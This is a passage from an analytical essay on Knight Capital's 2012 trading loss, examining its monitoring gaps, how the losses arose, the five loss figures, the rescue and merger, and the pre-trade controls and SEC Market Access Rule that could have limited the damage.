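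Knight's other records probably contained the information needed to trace the shares. An execution report normally includes an identifier for the order it fills, and staff could have traced that order back to SMARS. But tracing each execution this way takes time, and by 10:15 there were 4 million. If Knight had kept a separate account for surplus executions from SMARS, the account's name would have shown where the shares came from.

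*The Knight Capital Disaster* gives a further reason for the confusion. It says Knight's 2005 reorganisation of the code also broke the function that reported Power Peg's positions to the trading strategies, the programs that decide what to buy and sell. As a result, the new positions on 1 August did not belong to any strategy. The essay argues that Knight could have identified and shut down the right programs if the positions had been reported correctly.

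This agrees with the SEC's finding that the executions ended up in an account for unmatched trades, but the remedy would have worked differently than the essay suggests. The 212 parent orders came from customers of other brokers, not from a Knight trading strategy. Correct reporting might therefore have left staff without a program to shut down, but it could still have pointed them to the retail orders, and so to the software Knight had just installed for the Retail Liquidity Program.

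### PMON

Knight's main tool for watching risk was PMON, a position monitor that senior staff used to see positions after trades had taken place. When the market opened on 1 August, they saw a large volume of positions building up in the 33 Account.

PMON thus supplied a record to people who had the authority to act, but it sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits for the accounts or the trading groups. Someone looking at the 33 Account had to know already that its limit was $2 million to recognise that the figure on the screen was far too high. In Leveson's terms, PMON provided the feedback, and the person watching had to supply the rest of the process model.

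The SEC also found that PMON fell behind when trading was heavy, as it was that morning, and then gave inaccurate reports. The SEC did not say how far behind it fell. The gross position grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. At that rate, a screen one minute late would have understated it by about $150 million, or 75 times the limit of the 33 Account. *The Knight Capital Disaster* likewise reports that Knight's computers took some time to calculate the size of its losses and positions.

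*Engineering a Safer World* states that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel". An error that grows with trading volume is especially harmful in a risk monitor, because the readings are least accurate when people most need them. The delay was probably a lesser fault than the missing limits, because even a figure that was $150 million too low would have alarmed anyone who saw the $2 million limit beside it.

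*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) uses Knight to illustrate a method of estimating risk, and describes the firm's order execution as "fully autonomous with limited real-time monitoring". This is a fair description of PMON, but it could suggest that Knight needed only more monitoring. Even a faster and clearer screen would not have affected the orders until someone acted on what it showed.

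Leveson describes a similar arrangement at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands, where a reactor exploded in 2014 during a restart. As at Knight, a dangerous reading could lead to a shutdown only if a person acted on it. The automated control system did not stop the process when temperature and pressure rose to unsafe levels. Management seemed to rely on the operators to notice anything strange and intervene, but the operators expected alarms and fluctuating pressure during a restart and thought them normal. The operators were worse informed than Knight's staff in one respect, because the reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect its hotspots.

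### Position limits and the profit-and-loss shutdown

Knight also had position limits for some of its trading groups. The SEC objected that these limits did not account for outstanding orders, meaning orders sent but not yet filled.

A group with a limit of $10 million might hold $8 million of shares and have orders outstanding for another $5 million. A check of its positions alone would pass, because $8 million is under the limit. If all the orders filled, the group would hold $13 million, and no later check could undo the trades. A program that sends orders faster can have more of them outstanding at once, which makes the position alone a poorer measure of the firm's exposure.

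The SEC did not say whether these limits could block an order. In any case, they applied to trading groups, but the unwanted positions were accumulating in the 33 Account.

The SEC records in a footnote that Knight did have a control that automatically shuts down trading in certain strategies of one trading group when they exceed their profit-and-loss limits. To do this, a program must track what a strategy has gained or lost, compare the result with a maximum loss, and be able to halt the strategy's trading.

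The shutdown seems to have already existed on the morning of 1 August, because the SEC attached the footnote to a sentence about that morning, to qualify its finding that no automatic control had stopped the orders. But the footnote is in the present tense, in an order from October 2013, so Knight could conceivably have added the shutdown afterwards.

It could hardly have helped that morning, because the surplus trades belonged to none of the strategies it covered, so their losses would not have counted towards any of its limits. Halting a strategy would also have had no effect on the customer orders that SMARS was already handling.

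The footnote weakens one excuse for the rest of Knight's systems. If the shutdown dates from before the loss, Knight already knew how to connect a financial limit to an automatic stop, and had done so where it thought the risk justified it. Knight could have used a separate program to read the balance of the 33 Account every second or so and disconnect SMARS when the balance was too high, even if it was reluctant to slow down every order by adding checks to SMARS itself.

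### What each component lacked

The table lists what the SEC's order establishes about each component. The entries for Power Peg also rely on the reconstruction of its code given earlier.

| Component | What it recorded | Limit it contained | Could it block orders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power Peg in SMARS | No usable count of executions | The size of the parent order, with no count to compare it with | Yes, it could have stopped sending its own |
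| Order-handling component | That the parent orders were full | The size of the parent order | No sign that it could; SMARS did not receive the information |
| 33 Account | Executions that matched no unfilled order, mixed with other positions | $2 million gross | No |
| PMON | Positions after execution, late and inaccurate in heavy trading | None on display | No |
| Position limits of some trading groups | Positions, without outstanding orders | Yes | The SEC does not say |
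| Profit-and-loss shutdown | Gains and losses of certain strategies in one group | Yes | Yes, for those strategies only |

The order-handling component and the 33 Account each had a record and a limit, but neither could block an order. PMON had a record, but its users had to remember the limit. All three lacked a link to the router, SMARS, which had no record either. Its Power Peg code could stop sending orders, but it had no count of its own and received none from the components that still kept one.

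Knight had looked for weaknesses in its controls the year before, when the Market Access Rule was about to take effect, and concluded that it complied. The SEC found that this assessment had largely consisted of listing the existing controls and confirming that they functioned as intended. That method is poorly suited to finding missing links between systems. PMON could pass because it displayed positions as intended, at least when trading was light. The assessment did not consider that PMON could not block orders, or what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

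In the settlement, the SEC required Knight to hire an independent consultant to review, among other things, the "linkage, on an automated, pre-trade basis" between the firm's capital thresholds and its orders. For the 33 Account, Knight would have had to connect an existing limit to its own router.

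## How the trades lost money and how much

A firm that buys a share by mistake loses nothing if it can sell the share at the price it paid. Knight could not do this because it paid the spread on many of its trades, its own orders moved prices against it, and it had to close about $6.65 billion of positions in a hurry. The SEC did not divide the loss among these causes, but its totals show that the spread can explain only a small part.

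### The spread and the trades in Exelon

Nanex at first attributed the losses mainly to the spread. It saw purchases at the ask alternating with sales at the bid in several stocks, including Exelon, a US electricity company. According to International Business Times, Nanex calculated that each pair of trades in Exelon lost about 15 cents a share, and that there were about 40 pairs a second. If each trade was for 100 shares, the loss was about $600 a second, or $1.6 million over 45 minutes.

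Exelon traded unusually often. The SEC's totals average about ten executions a second per stock. Nanex found several stocks with more than 100 trades a second, according to an extract from its first report in the blog post *Nanex* (2012), but that figure includes trades between other firms.

Even if Knight had traded every stock in the way Nanex described, the spread would account for less than 7 percent of the loss. The 397 million shares would make 198.5 million pairs of one share bought and one sold, and at 15 cents a pair Knight would have lost about $30 million. To lose the whole amount, it would have had to lose about $2.30 a pair. Nanex noted that spreads are very wide when the market opens, but it is hard to believe that they averaged $2.30 for 45 minutes.

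Nanex also changed its mind about Exelon. In its later text, which Durden reproduced, it listed Exelon among the stocks in which Knight's own market-making software had taken the other side of the trades. If so, these were wash sales, in which the buyer and the seller are really the same party. The 15 cents that one Knight program lost would have gone to another, and the firm would have lost nothing on the trades themselves.

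Nanex linked the idea that Knight traded with itself to its mistaken theory of a test program, but the idea may still be correct. Knight was one of the largest market makers in the country, so some of Power Peg's orders probably traded against Knight's own quotes. Nanex could not confirm this because the public record of trades does not name the buyer or the seller.

### How far round trips fit the positions

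A program that buys and sells the same number of shares ends the morning with no position, so repeated round trips cannot explain the positions Knight was left with.

Power Peg had no obvious reason to make round trips. It presumably bought when the customer wanted to buy and sold when the customer wanted to sell, so it would have done both in one stock only if it had received at least one buy order and one sell order for that stock. The 212 parent orders covered 154 stocks, so at most 58 stocks had more than one order and at least 96 had exactly one. In those 96 stocks, Power Peg should have traded in one direction all morning. Exelon may have been among the others, with one customer buying and another selling.

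The SEC did not publish the total value of the trades, which would show how much of the buying and selling cancelled out, but it can be roughly estimated from Knight's ordinary business. Bloomberg News' *Knight Survives Another Day With Short-Term Financing* (2012) gives the market-making unit's daily average for June 2012 as $19.5 billion of equities and 711 million exchange-listed shares, or about $27 a share. At that price, the 397 million shares traded would be worth nearly $11 billion. The final positions came to about 60 percent of this, so the other 40 percent, a little over $4 billion, would have been purchases and sales that offset each other. At 15 cents a pair, these would have cost about $12 million.

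The estimate depends heavily on the average share price, and the 154 stocks may not have resembled Knight's usual mix. At an average of about $17, all the trades would have been worth only as much as the final positions, so there could have been no round trips. At $40, more than half of the trading would have cancelled out. Nanex's pattern could therefore describe some of the stocks without contradicting the SEC's findings, but it doesn't account for most of the loss.

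### How Knight moved prices against itself

Splitting a large order into small ones keeps the price down only if the program stops or waits for new sellers, and Power Peg did neither. Its 100-share purchases added up to the kind of large order that a router is meant to avoid placing. Sellers who noticed the demand may also have withdrawn their offers and asked for higher prices.

According to the SEC, Knight's executions made up more than 20 percent of trading volume in 75 of the 154 stocks and contributed to price moves of more than 5 percent. In 37 of those, Knight accounted for more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10 percent. Where one firm makes up over half the trading and always trades in the same direction, it is the most likely cause of the move. Knight may not have been the only cause, since other traders were reacting to the same prices and the opening is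 volatile anyway. The largest move in any stock was 151 percent, according to Bloomberg News.

These price moves transferred money between traders. The SEC found that traders selling a stock that Knight was buying received a better price than usual, while other buyers paid more.

Popper wrote the day after the event that Knight's purchases had pushed many stocks up, and that the firm appeared to have lost money selling them back at lower prices. This describes only about half of the loss-making positions. In the 74 stocks where Knight was short, its sales pushed prices down, and it lost money because it, or whoever took over the position, had to buy the shares back at a higher price.

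The large losses came from individual stocks that moved back after Knight had pushed them away from their usual prices. A fall in the whole market could not have done the same damage, because Knight's net position was only about $350 million. If every stock had fallen by 1 percent, Knight would have lost about $3.5 million.

### A gain on paper

The firm's own buying pushes prices up, so the firm appears to be making money while the buying continues. This price impact can mislead any program that tries to detect trouble by watching profits.

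In an invented example, a program buys 1 million shares of a stock that starts at $10. Its purchases raise the price steadily to $11, so it pays an average of $10.50 a share.

| Shares bought so far | Current price | Money spent | Value at current price | Gain on paper | Result if the price returns to $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | $10.25 | $2.53 million | $2.56 million | $0.03 million | Loss of $0.03 million |
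| 500,000 | $10.50 | $5.13 million | $5.25 million | $0.13 million | Loss of $0.13 million |
| 750,000 | $10.75 | $7.78 million | $8.06 million | $0.28 million | Loss of $0.28 million |
| 1,000,000 | $11.00 | $10.50 million | $11.00 million | $0.50 million | Loss of $0.50 million |

When the buying ends, the program holds shares that cost $10.5 million and values them at $11 million, a gain of $0.5 million. If the price then returns to $10 before the program sells, the shares are worth $10 million and the firm has lost $0.5 million. In this example, the paper gain always equals the later loss. Both grow with the square of the number of shares, so buying twice as many makes them four times as large.

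The program values all the shares it has bought at the price of its last purchase. But nobody has offered to buy a million shares at $11, and the price is that high only because the program is still buying. A short position also looks more profitable than it is, because the program's sales lower the price at which it seems able to buy the shares back.

A shutdown triggered by losses could therefore have stayed inactive while the positions grew or even showed a profit. A safer method is to value the shares at the price before the buying began, or at an estimate of what a quick sale would bring. A limit on the size of the position avoids the problem because it does not depend on whether the firm is making or losing money.

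How far this happened at Knight is unknown, because the SEC did not report what profit or loss Knight's screens showed. The results on screen must have been more mixed than in the example, because any spread that Knight paid would have appeared as a loss at once, and some prices may have reversed well before 10:15.

A gain or loss is unrealised, or "on paper", while the firm still holds the shares, and realised when it sells them. A securities firm like Knight reports its holdings at current value, so a paper loss reduces its equity straight away, though the amount can still change. When the orders stopped, most of Knight's loss was on paper, and its final size depended on how 154 share prices moved during the day and on the terms of the sale. According to Durden, early guesses in the market put the loss at $150 million to $250 million.

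Popper's headline figure of "$10 million a minute" is the final loss divided by 45 minutes. It gives a good idea of the scale, but Knight did not lose the money at that rate, because some of the loss arose after the router had stopped.

### The sale to Goldman Sachs

In the invented example, the firm loses $0.5 million if it can sell all one million shares at $10. But selling that many may push the price down. If the price falls from $10 to $9 as the firm sells, it receives $9.50 on average and loses $1 million. It can sell slowly to reduce this effect, but the price may move further in the meantime. It can also sell all the shares at once to another firm, which will demand a discount for taking them on.

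Knight seems to have chosen to sell the positions in one block. Bloomberg News, citing one unnamed person, reported that Knight turned to the investment bank Goldman Sachs on 1 August to take them over. The blog post *all eyes on knight capital group inc* (2012) cites unnamed sources who told the television channel CNBC that Knight was reluctant to sell on the open market, waited until official trading ended at 4 p.m., and sold the positions to Goldman in one block late that day.

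The sale to Goldman is well supported, though the evidence for its terms is weaker. Two news organisations reported the same buyer and date, and Knight announced on 2 August that it had disposed of all the positions, which would have been difficult in a few hours without a buyer of Goldman's size. Goldman's spokesman told Bloomberg that he could not comment, and the SEC's order does not name a buyer.

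CNBC's sources reportedly said that Goldman "charged" $440 million for the transaction. This was probably the difference between what the positions had cost Knight and what Goldman paid for them, in which case it includes whatever Knight had already lost before Goldman became involved. It cannot have been a fee on top of the trading loss, because Knight's first estimate of its whole loss was also $440 million.

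The discount probably accounts for a good part of the loss, unless Knight's largest positions were in the stocks that moved most. On positions of $6.65 billion, each percentage point of discount costs $66.5 million. The total loss was about 6.9 percent of the gross position. Without any discount, a stock that behaved like the one in the table would have had to rise by about 15 percent and fall all the way back to cause a loss of that proportion. The SEC reported moves of more than 10 percent in 37 stocks, under a quarter of the total.

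Knight had good reasons to accept one. US trades then settled three business days after they were made, so by Monday 6 August it would have to pay for the shares it had bought and deliver the ones it had sold. At the end of June it had $365 million in cash and about $70 million available from a credit line, according to an analyst cited by Bloomberg News, while its long positions alone came to $3.5 billion. The SEC found that Knight had made its short sales without first arranging to borrow the shares or establishing that it could. Other traders also knew by Wednesday afternoon that Knight was in difficulty. If it had begun to unwind the positions in the open market, they could have guessed which stocks it had to trade and adjusted their prices accordingly.

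### Why most trades stood

Cancelling the trades would have been cheaper for Knight than selling the positions. The NYSE reviewed trading in 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, those whose prices had swung by at least 30 percent in the first 45 minutes. Bloomberg News reported that even in these six, the exchange cancelled only the trades made at the height of the volatility.

The exchange decided which trades to cancel by how far the price had moved, so it did not matter that Knight had never meant to trade. Most of the unwanted trades took place at fairly ordinary prices. The 37 stocks that the SEC identified had moved by more than 10 percent, but evidently few of them reached the 30 percent threshold.

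This was hard on Knight but defensible. The other party to each trade could not have known that the order was a mistake, and might since have spent the money or resold the shares. Cancelling a sale after the price has fallen hands the loss back to the seller. A firm that could cancel all its accidental trades would also have less reason to prevent them, and might be tempted to keep the profitable ones.

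### Five figures for one loss

Published figures for the loss range from $440 million to $468.1 million. They differ mainly in their date and in whether they include professional fees.

| Figure | Where it comes from | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| About $440 million | Knight's statement of 2 August 2012 | First estimate of the trading loss, before tax |
| $457.6 million | Knight's third-quarter results, 17 October 2012 | Trading loss |
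| $461.1 million | The same results | Trading loss and $3.5 million in professional fees |
| $468.1 million | Knight's annual report for 2012 | Trading loss and later legal and professional costs |
| "Over $460 million" | SEC order, October 2013 | Loss from the unwanted positions |

The best figure for the loss from the trades alone is $457.6 million, from the third-quarter results of Knight Capital Group (2012). Knight did not explain there why this was $17.6 million higher than its first estimate, but it had made that estimate within a day of the event and called it approximate, so a 4 percent revision is not surprising. One footnote in the results gives the trading loss as $456.6 million, which looks like a typing error because $457.6 million appears several times elsewhere in the document.

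Legal and professional costs had reached $10.5 million by the end of the year, bringing the total in Knight Capital Group's annual report, *Form 10-K*, to $468.1 million. None of these figures includes the SEC's $12 million fine, which came later.

In its order, the SEC described the loss both as "over $460 million" and as a realised loss of $460 million. The second figure is a reasonable rounding of $457.6 million. The first fits $461.1 million better, but that sum includes fees, which are not a loss on the positions. The discrepancy is too small to affect any argument about the case.

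The SEC's figure of $460 million works out to an average loss of about $1.16 per share traded, $115 per execution, and $2.2 million for each of the 212 small customer orders.

Excluding 1 August, Knight's market makers took in 1.04 basis points on the shares they traded in the third quarter, or about one cent per $100. At that rate, they would have had to trade $4.4 trillion of shares to make up the $457.6 million loss. This would have taken more than a year at the quarter's average pace of $16.7 billion a day, even before paying the firm's expenses.

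The figures so far are before tax. In its third-quarter results, Knight Capital Group put the cost of the event at $2.46 per share after tax. That is per share of Knight's own stock, not per share traded, and comes to about $298 million across 121 million shares. The difference from $461.1 million is the tax Knight expected to save because of the loss.

### The rescue and the merger

Knight had about $1.5 billion in equity before the $440 million loss and more than $1 billion on paper after it. An analyst quoted by Bloomberg News put the loss at about 40 percent of book value, another name for equity. The proportion is nearer 30 percent if the calculation includes goodwill and other intangible assets, which are mainly what Knight had paid for other companies above the value of their measurable assets. These assets cannot help a firm pay its immediate bills.

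Knight risked running out of cash, or of firms willing to deal with it. The retail brokers TD Ameritrade and Scottrade sent their orders elsewhere but returned on Friday 3 August, when Vanguard and Fidelity were still staying away. Knight's share price fell by about a third on Wednesday and by another 63 percent on Thursday, to $2.58. InvestmentNews quoted an analyst at the brokerage Stifel Nicolaus who doubted that Knight could last much more than a week without a buyer. Short-term financing kept it operating until the weekend.

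On Sunday 5 August, Knight's auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, added a warning to the previous year's accounts. According to Knight Capital Group's *Financial Statements and Supplementary Data*, the loss raised "substantial doubt" about whether the company could continue in business. In a notice about the rescue the next day, Knight wrote that the loss had made customers and trading partners lose confidence, and that the resulting shortage of cash would have threatened its ability to operate (Knight Capital Group, 2012).

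The rescue came that Monday, the day the trades had to settle. A group of investors paid $400 million for preferred shares convertible into about 267 million ordinary shares, at $1.50 each. Knight's ordinary shares had closed at $4.05 on Friday. *Knight rescued after $400M cash infusion from clients* (Goff, 2012) lists GETCO, the investment company Blackstone, Stifel Nicolaus, TD Ameritrade and the investment bank Stephens among the investors. Several were Knight's customers, so they had a direct interest in its survival.

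The investors received a 73 percent stake, which left the existing shareholders with 27 percent. In its accounts, Knight valued the benefit of the low conversion price at $373.4 million. This was a noncash cost to the existing shareholders, and not much smaller than the trading loss. Raising the money also cost Knight $40.5 million in fees and other expenses, so it received $359.5 million.

Knight may have had a better offer from the hedge fund Citadel. Berkowitz and McCrank (2012) of Reuters cited people familiar with the negotiations who said Citadel's bid might have left more for existing shareholders. Knight and its bankers had approached about 90 possible investors in five days and had little time to compare offers or bargain.

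The money restored the business. Customers returned, and Knight made a small profit in the third quarter, excluding the loss and related charges. The event also forced the company to reassess the value of its earlier acquisitions, and it wrote off another $143 million, mostly goodwill from those deals. On 19 December 2012 Knight agreed to merge with GETCO, one of the firms that had rescued it, and on 1 July 2013 the two became KCG Holdings.

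## Limits that could have stopped the orders, and the rule that required them

Knight's loss depended largely on how big its positions had become by the time the router stopped. A pre-trade limit, an automatic check that blocks an order before it reaches the market, could have kept those positions small, but only if it measured the number of orders or the positions they added up to. Nothing else about the orders was unusual, as each was for about 100 shares.

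Brokers use several kinds of control, which would have performed very differently that morning.

| Control | What it checks | Effect on 1 August 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Price band | Whether an order's price is too far from the market | Did not cover the 212 orders; would have acted late, and in a minority of stocks |
| Order size | Shares or dollars in a single order | None |
| Message rate | Orders and cancellations sent in a given time | Would probably have acted |
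| Comparison of outgoing with incoming orders | Whether child orders add up to more than the parent order | Would have acted within about a second |
| Gross position | Long plus short positions in an account or group | Would have acted within about a second at the 33 Account's limit |
| Firm-wide capital threshold | Exposure of the whole firm | Would have acted after some minutes |
| Loss | Money that an account or strategy has lost | Uncertain |
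| Kill switch | Nothing; a person or another control has to trigger it | Would have acted as soon as somebody used it |

### The 9.5 percent price band

Knight had a price band in SMARS. According to the SEC, it capped buy orders at 9.5 percent above the best offer when the parent order arrived and set a floor for sell orders at 9.5 percent below the best bid. Child orders inherited these limits. If a stock had a bid of $20.00 and an ask of $20.02 when the parent order arrived, Knight could not have bought it through SMARS for more than $21.92 or sold it for less than $18.10.

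The band did not apply to orders meant for the opening auction, in which an exchange matches the waiting orders in a stock at a single price. The 212 orders that caused the trouble were of this type, and Knight had received them before the market opened. The SEC did not explain the exemption, but the reason was probably that before the opening there is often no dependable bid or offer from which to measure 9.5 percent. The exemption made sense for the auction but not for the next 45 minutes, when Power Peg was still trading on these orders and the market had plenty of bids and offers.

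Even without the exemption, Power Peg could have traded most of the stocks all morning unhindered by the band, which had no effect until a stock's price had moved by 9.5 percent. Only the 37 stocks that the SEC singled out for moves of more than 10 percent, and perhaps a few others, could have reached the cap or floor.

A price band limits the loss on each share but not the number of shares bought. In the earlier invented example, a program buys a million shares and pushes the price from $10 to $11. A cap of $10.95 would take effect only after the program had bought 950,000 shares, and the program could still buy from anyone willing to sell at $10.95 or less.

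One good feature of Knight's band was that it measured from the price when the parent order arrived. If SMARS had recalculated the cap from the latest offer before each child order, Power Peg's own buying would have raised the cap along with the price. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, now recommends a similar fixed starting point. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) lists it as good practice to compare a large order's child orders with the market price when the first one went out, so that the firm can see how far they have moved the price together.

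### Order size and message rate

A limit on order size, which guards against typing errors such as a trader entering 1,000,000 shares instead of 1,000, would not have stopped these orders. The parent orders were small, and a child order for 100 shares was worth $2,700 at $27 a share, the average for Knight's market makers in June.

A limit on the message rate had a better chance. Knight normally traded about 725 million shares a day, and SMARS handled roughly a tenth of that, or about 3,100 shares a second over a trading day of six and a half hours. On 1 August SMARS averaged 147,000 shares a second, nearly 50 times as many. Trading is always heavier at the opening, but a limit of ten or even twenty times the router's usual rate would probably have acted. It might not have done so in the first minute, since the pace may have been slower before Knight removed the new code from the other seven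 servers. (Shares are only a rough guide to messages, because one order can fill in several pieces or not at all.)

How much a limit reduces losses also depends on what the system does when the limit is reached. Some systems only hold back the excess orders. If SMARS had been limited to 100 orders a second, and each had led to one execution of average size, Knight would have traded about 27 million shares in 45 minutes instead of 397 million. At the same average loss per share, it would have lost about $31 million. It would have lost far less if the limit had shut down the router on the first breach.

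A separate limit for each parent order would be more sensitive than a limit on the router's total message rate. Dividing thousands of orders among many exchanges may require 1,500 messages a second, but filling one retail customer's order should not take 19,000 trades.

### Comparing what leaves the router with what enters it

To make the comparison that the SEC found missing, a separate program would keep a running total for each parent order and block a new child order whenever

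*shares executed + shares in outstanding child orders + shares in the new child order > size of the parent order*

For example, a customer may have ordered 500 shares, with 400 already bought and a child order for another 100 outstanding. The total is 500, so the program blocks the next child order, which would raise it to 600. If the exchange cancels the outstanding order without filling it, the total falls to 400 and the router may send another. A limit on the sum of all child orders sent would be too strict, because routers often cancel an unfilled order at one exchange and try again at another.

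At the average pace of 1 August, this check would have stopped a 500-share order in less than a second and left Knight with no surplus shares. It is the best of the controls considered here because nobody has to guess at a threshold. The limit is the size of the customer's order, which a router working for that customer has no reason to exceed.

The check needs its own count. If it had relied on the cumulative quantity function inside Power Peg, it would have stopped working in 2005 along with everything else that depended on that count.

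### How long a position limit would have taken

A gross position limit caps the long and short positions of an account or trading group. A firm-wide capital threshold covers all accounts and groups together, so that ten desks, each within its own limit, cannot jointly take on more than the firm can afford.

Knight's unwanted positions grew to $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. Dividing a limit by that rate gives the time the router would have taken to reach the limit. The last column of the table applies 6.9 percent, the ratio of the final loss to the final positions.

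| Limit on gross position | Time to reach it | Loss at the same ratio |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million (33 Account) | 0.8 seconds | $140,000 |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $1 billion | 6 minutes 46 seconds | $69 million |
| None, as on the day | 45 minutes | $457.6 million |

The times assume that the positions grew at a steady pace, which is unlikely. If they grew at half the average rate at first, Knight would have reached each limit in twice the time. The loss would hardly change, because Knight would have held the same position when it stopped.

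The calculation also assumes that execution reports arrive immediately, and an error in this assumption would matter more. If reports arrived ten seconds late, the router would add about $25 million in positions before the limit took effect. That is a small excess over a $1 billion limit, but more than twelve times the 33 Account's entire limit. PMON, the firm's position monitor, was running late that morning, so a limit based on its figures would have had this problem.

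Finally, the calculation ignores outstanding orders. If each of the 212 parent orders had one child order for 100 shares waiting at an exchange, the child orders would have been worth about $570,000 at $27 a share, over a quarter of the $2 million limit. A check that counted them would have reached the limit sooner.

The losses in the table are probably too high for the smaller limits. Knight's large positions cost it more per share than small ones would have, because they moved prices further and Knight had to sell them in a hurry. If the loss grew with the square of the position, as in the invented example, a $100 million position would have cost about $100,000 instead of $7 million. The true figure is probably between the two, and either would have been a minor expense for Knight.

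A firm-wide threshold would have protected Knight much less, because it has to leave room for normal business. At the end of June, the group's ordinary long and short stock positions came to $2.9 billion. Suppose Knight had set a threshold of $4 billion and held its usual positions on 1 August. SMARS could then have added $1.1 billion, which would have taken about seven and a half minutes and cost up to $76 million. Knight would have survived that, but its existing $2 million limit on the 33 Account would have been far more useful if it could have blocked orders. Knight would also have had to decide in advance which systems to cut off when the account exceeded that limit.

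### Loss limits and kill switches

Knight's automatic loss limit covered only certain strategies in one trading group. It is hard to say when a similar limit on SMARS would have triggered, because the router's own orders moved prices, and the resulting paper gains could have hidden the losses for some time.

A person who suspects a fault can use a kill switch to cut a system off from the market without first diagnosing the problem. Such a switch could have stopped SMARS at any moment after 9:30, provided it blocked new orders as well as cancelling outstanding ones. Power Peg's orders were filling quickly, so a switch that only cancelled orders would have caught very few, and Power Peg would have sent more. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for halting SMARS when the router itself was behaving abnormally.

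### What limits cost

Checking every order takes time, and if a router reaches an exchange late, somebody else may already have bought the shares. Checking the total position once a second delays nothing, but at Knight's pace it would have let through up to $2.5 million between checks. The delay from checking each order is evidently tolerable today. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covers ten firms that trade with their own money, a business in which speed matters. Many of them ran their checks on an internal server that blocked any order that breached a limit.

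False stops are a more serious drawback. Judging by its usual volume, SMARS obtained more than 700,000 executions a day. If a check wrongly shut down the router once per million executions, it would do so three or four times a week. Each time, customers would wait for their trades, and some would take their business elsewhere. A market maker might also be left holding shares it was about to sell, so a good position limit still lets through orders that reduce the position.

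Raising a limit reduces false stops, but a limit high enough to avoid them entirely may also fail to stop harmful orders. FINRA still finds brokers whose limits are unreasonable for their type of business, and brokers without proper procedures for changing limits during the day. Some don't require anyone to approve an increase or record the reason for it, or don't ensure that temporary increases end.

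Using two thresholds eases the problem. The European Securities and Markets Authority's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) distinguishes hard blocks from soft blocks. A soft block has a lower threshold and warns the trader, who may override it. A trader cannot override a hard block, and may not get around it by splitting the order into smaller ones. Changing a hard block's threshold requires a thorough review involving the firm's risk and compliance staff. On 1 August a soft block alone would have left the decision to whoever saw the warning, and the orders came from a program rather than a trader.

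### The Market Access Rule

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in November 2010. Its first requirements took effect on 14 July 2011, and some others on 30 November. The rule covers a broker's trading for itself and for its customers, including customers who send their own orders to an exchange under the broker's name. The SEC found that Knight violated each of the parts below.

| Part of the rule | What a broker must do | What the SEC found at Knight |
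|---|---|---|
| (b) | Establish, document and maintain controls reasonably designed to manage the risks of market access | Inadequate controls on installing new code and on unused code, little guidance on responding to incidents, and an incomplete written description |
| (c)(1)(i) | Prevent orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, in the aggregate, for each customer and for the broker itself | No link between capital thresholds and the sending of orders |
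| (c)(1)(ii) | Prevent erroneous orders, meaning those outside suitable price or size limits, singly or over a short period, and apparent duplicates | No adequate controls between SMARS and the market |
| (e)(1) | Review at least once a year whether the controls are effective | Reviews that did not consider a malfunction in SMARS |
| (e)(2) | Have the chief executive certify each year that the controls comply | A certificate that referred only to "processes" |

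"In the aggregate" means that the broker has to add up exposures across its systems. If a customer with a $50 million threshold builds up $20 million through each of three trading desks, every desk may be within its own limit, but the customer is $10 million over that threshold.

The provision on erroneous orders fits Knight's case well because it covers orders sent over a short period as well as single orders, and duplicates as well as orders of the wrong size. Power Peg's orders were unreasonable only when taken together. The provision, as the SEC summarised it, does not specify where in a firm's systems the check must be, but the SEC faulted Knight for having no adequate check immediately before SMARS sent its orders to the market. This was a reasonable reading, because an earlier check cannot stop erroneous orders that the router itself creates.

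The rule lets each broker set its own thresholds, provided that they are appropriate and the controls are "reasonably designed". This is sensible, since a limit that suits a large market maker would be far too loose for a small broker. But a firm could install every required control, set high thresholds, and still lose a great deal. A threshold of $4 billion, as in the example above, might have satisfied the provision on capital, leaving the provision on erroneous orders as the main protection.

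### How Knight reviewed its own controls

Knight's compliance department led the first review, the inventory of existing controls, in discussions with the business and technology units. The participants recorded too little of their reasoning for later reviewers to notice that nobody had asked what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

When the SEC announced the case, Daniel Hawke of its enforcement division said brokers should ask of each component "what would happen if the component malfunctions" and what would limit the harm. Knight could have answered this quickly for SMARS, without knowing about Power Peg, the reused flag or the missed server. Its other checks on erroneous orders all came before the router, so only the price band could block orders that SMARS should not have sent.

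The SEC counted SMARS among Knight's primary systems for reaching the market, and sending too many orders is one of the first faults anyone would think of in a router. Knight could arguably have foreseen this one, though such judgments are easier in hindsight and a firm with hundreds of components cannot foresee every way each might fail.

The written description of the controls, which the rule also required, was never ready in time to help. The SEC traced its progress:

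- By the deadline of July 2011, the compliance department had an incomplete list of systems and controls.
- In September it drafted a fuller account, which left out the Electronic Trading Group, a large source of Knight's own trading.
- The draft of January 2012 covered parts of that group but not the Lead Market Making desk.
- Knight added the desk in July 2012, a year after the deadline and within weeks of the loss.

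Knight's written procedures also assigned regular reviews of its controls to a supervisory control group and required a senior manager from the relevant business to approve the work. Some of these procedures were unclear, and staff disagreed about whether they had to evaluate the controls or only confirm that they existed. The procedure meant to test whether the controls were reasonable did not cover firm-wide capital thresholds or duplicate orders, both of which the rule names. The reviewers also had to spend considerable time correcting the written description before they could evaluate anything.

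Knight seems to have put a great deal of work into the wrong question. It had documents, reviewers and managers' approvals, but the reviews did not consider whether it needed controls on SMARS malfunctions, on the installation of code or on unused code left on its servers.

### The loss of October 2011

The Lead Market Making desk's mistake with test data in October 2011 should have warned Knight. It cost the firm nearly $7.5 million, about as much as the loss estimated above for 1 August with a $100 million limit. Knight then made the desk's system stop quoting after any execution, limited it to market hours, and added a check of the test data to its disaster-recovery checklist.

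Each change made it harder for the same accident to happen again. But Knight did not consider whether it could prevent erroneous orders from any system, whatever their cause. The SEC found that Knight still had no mechanism to test whether its systems were relying on old data.

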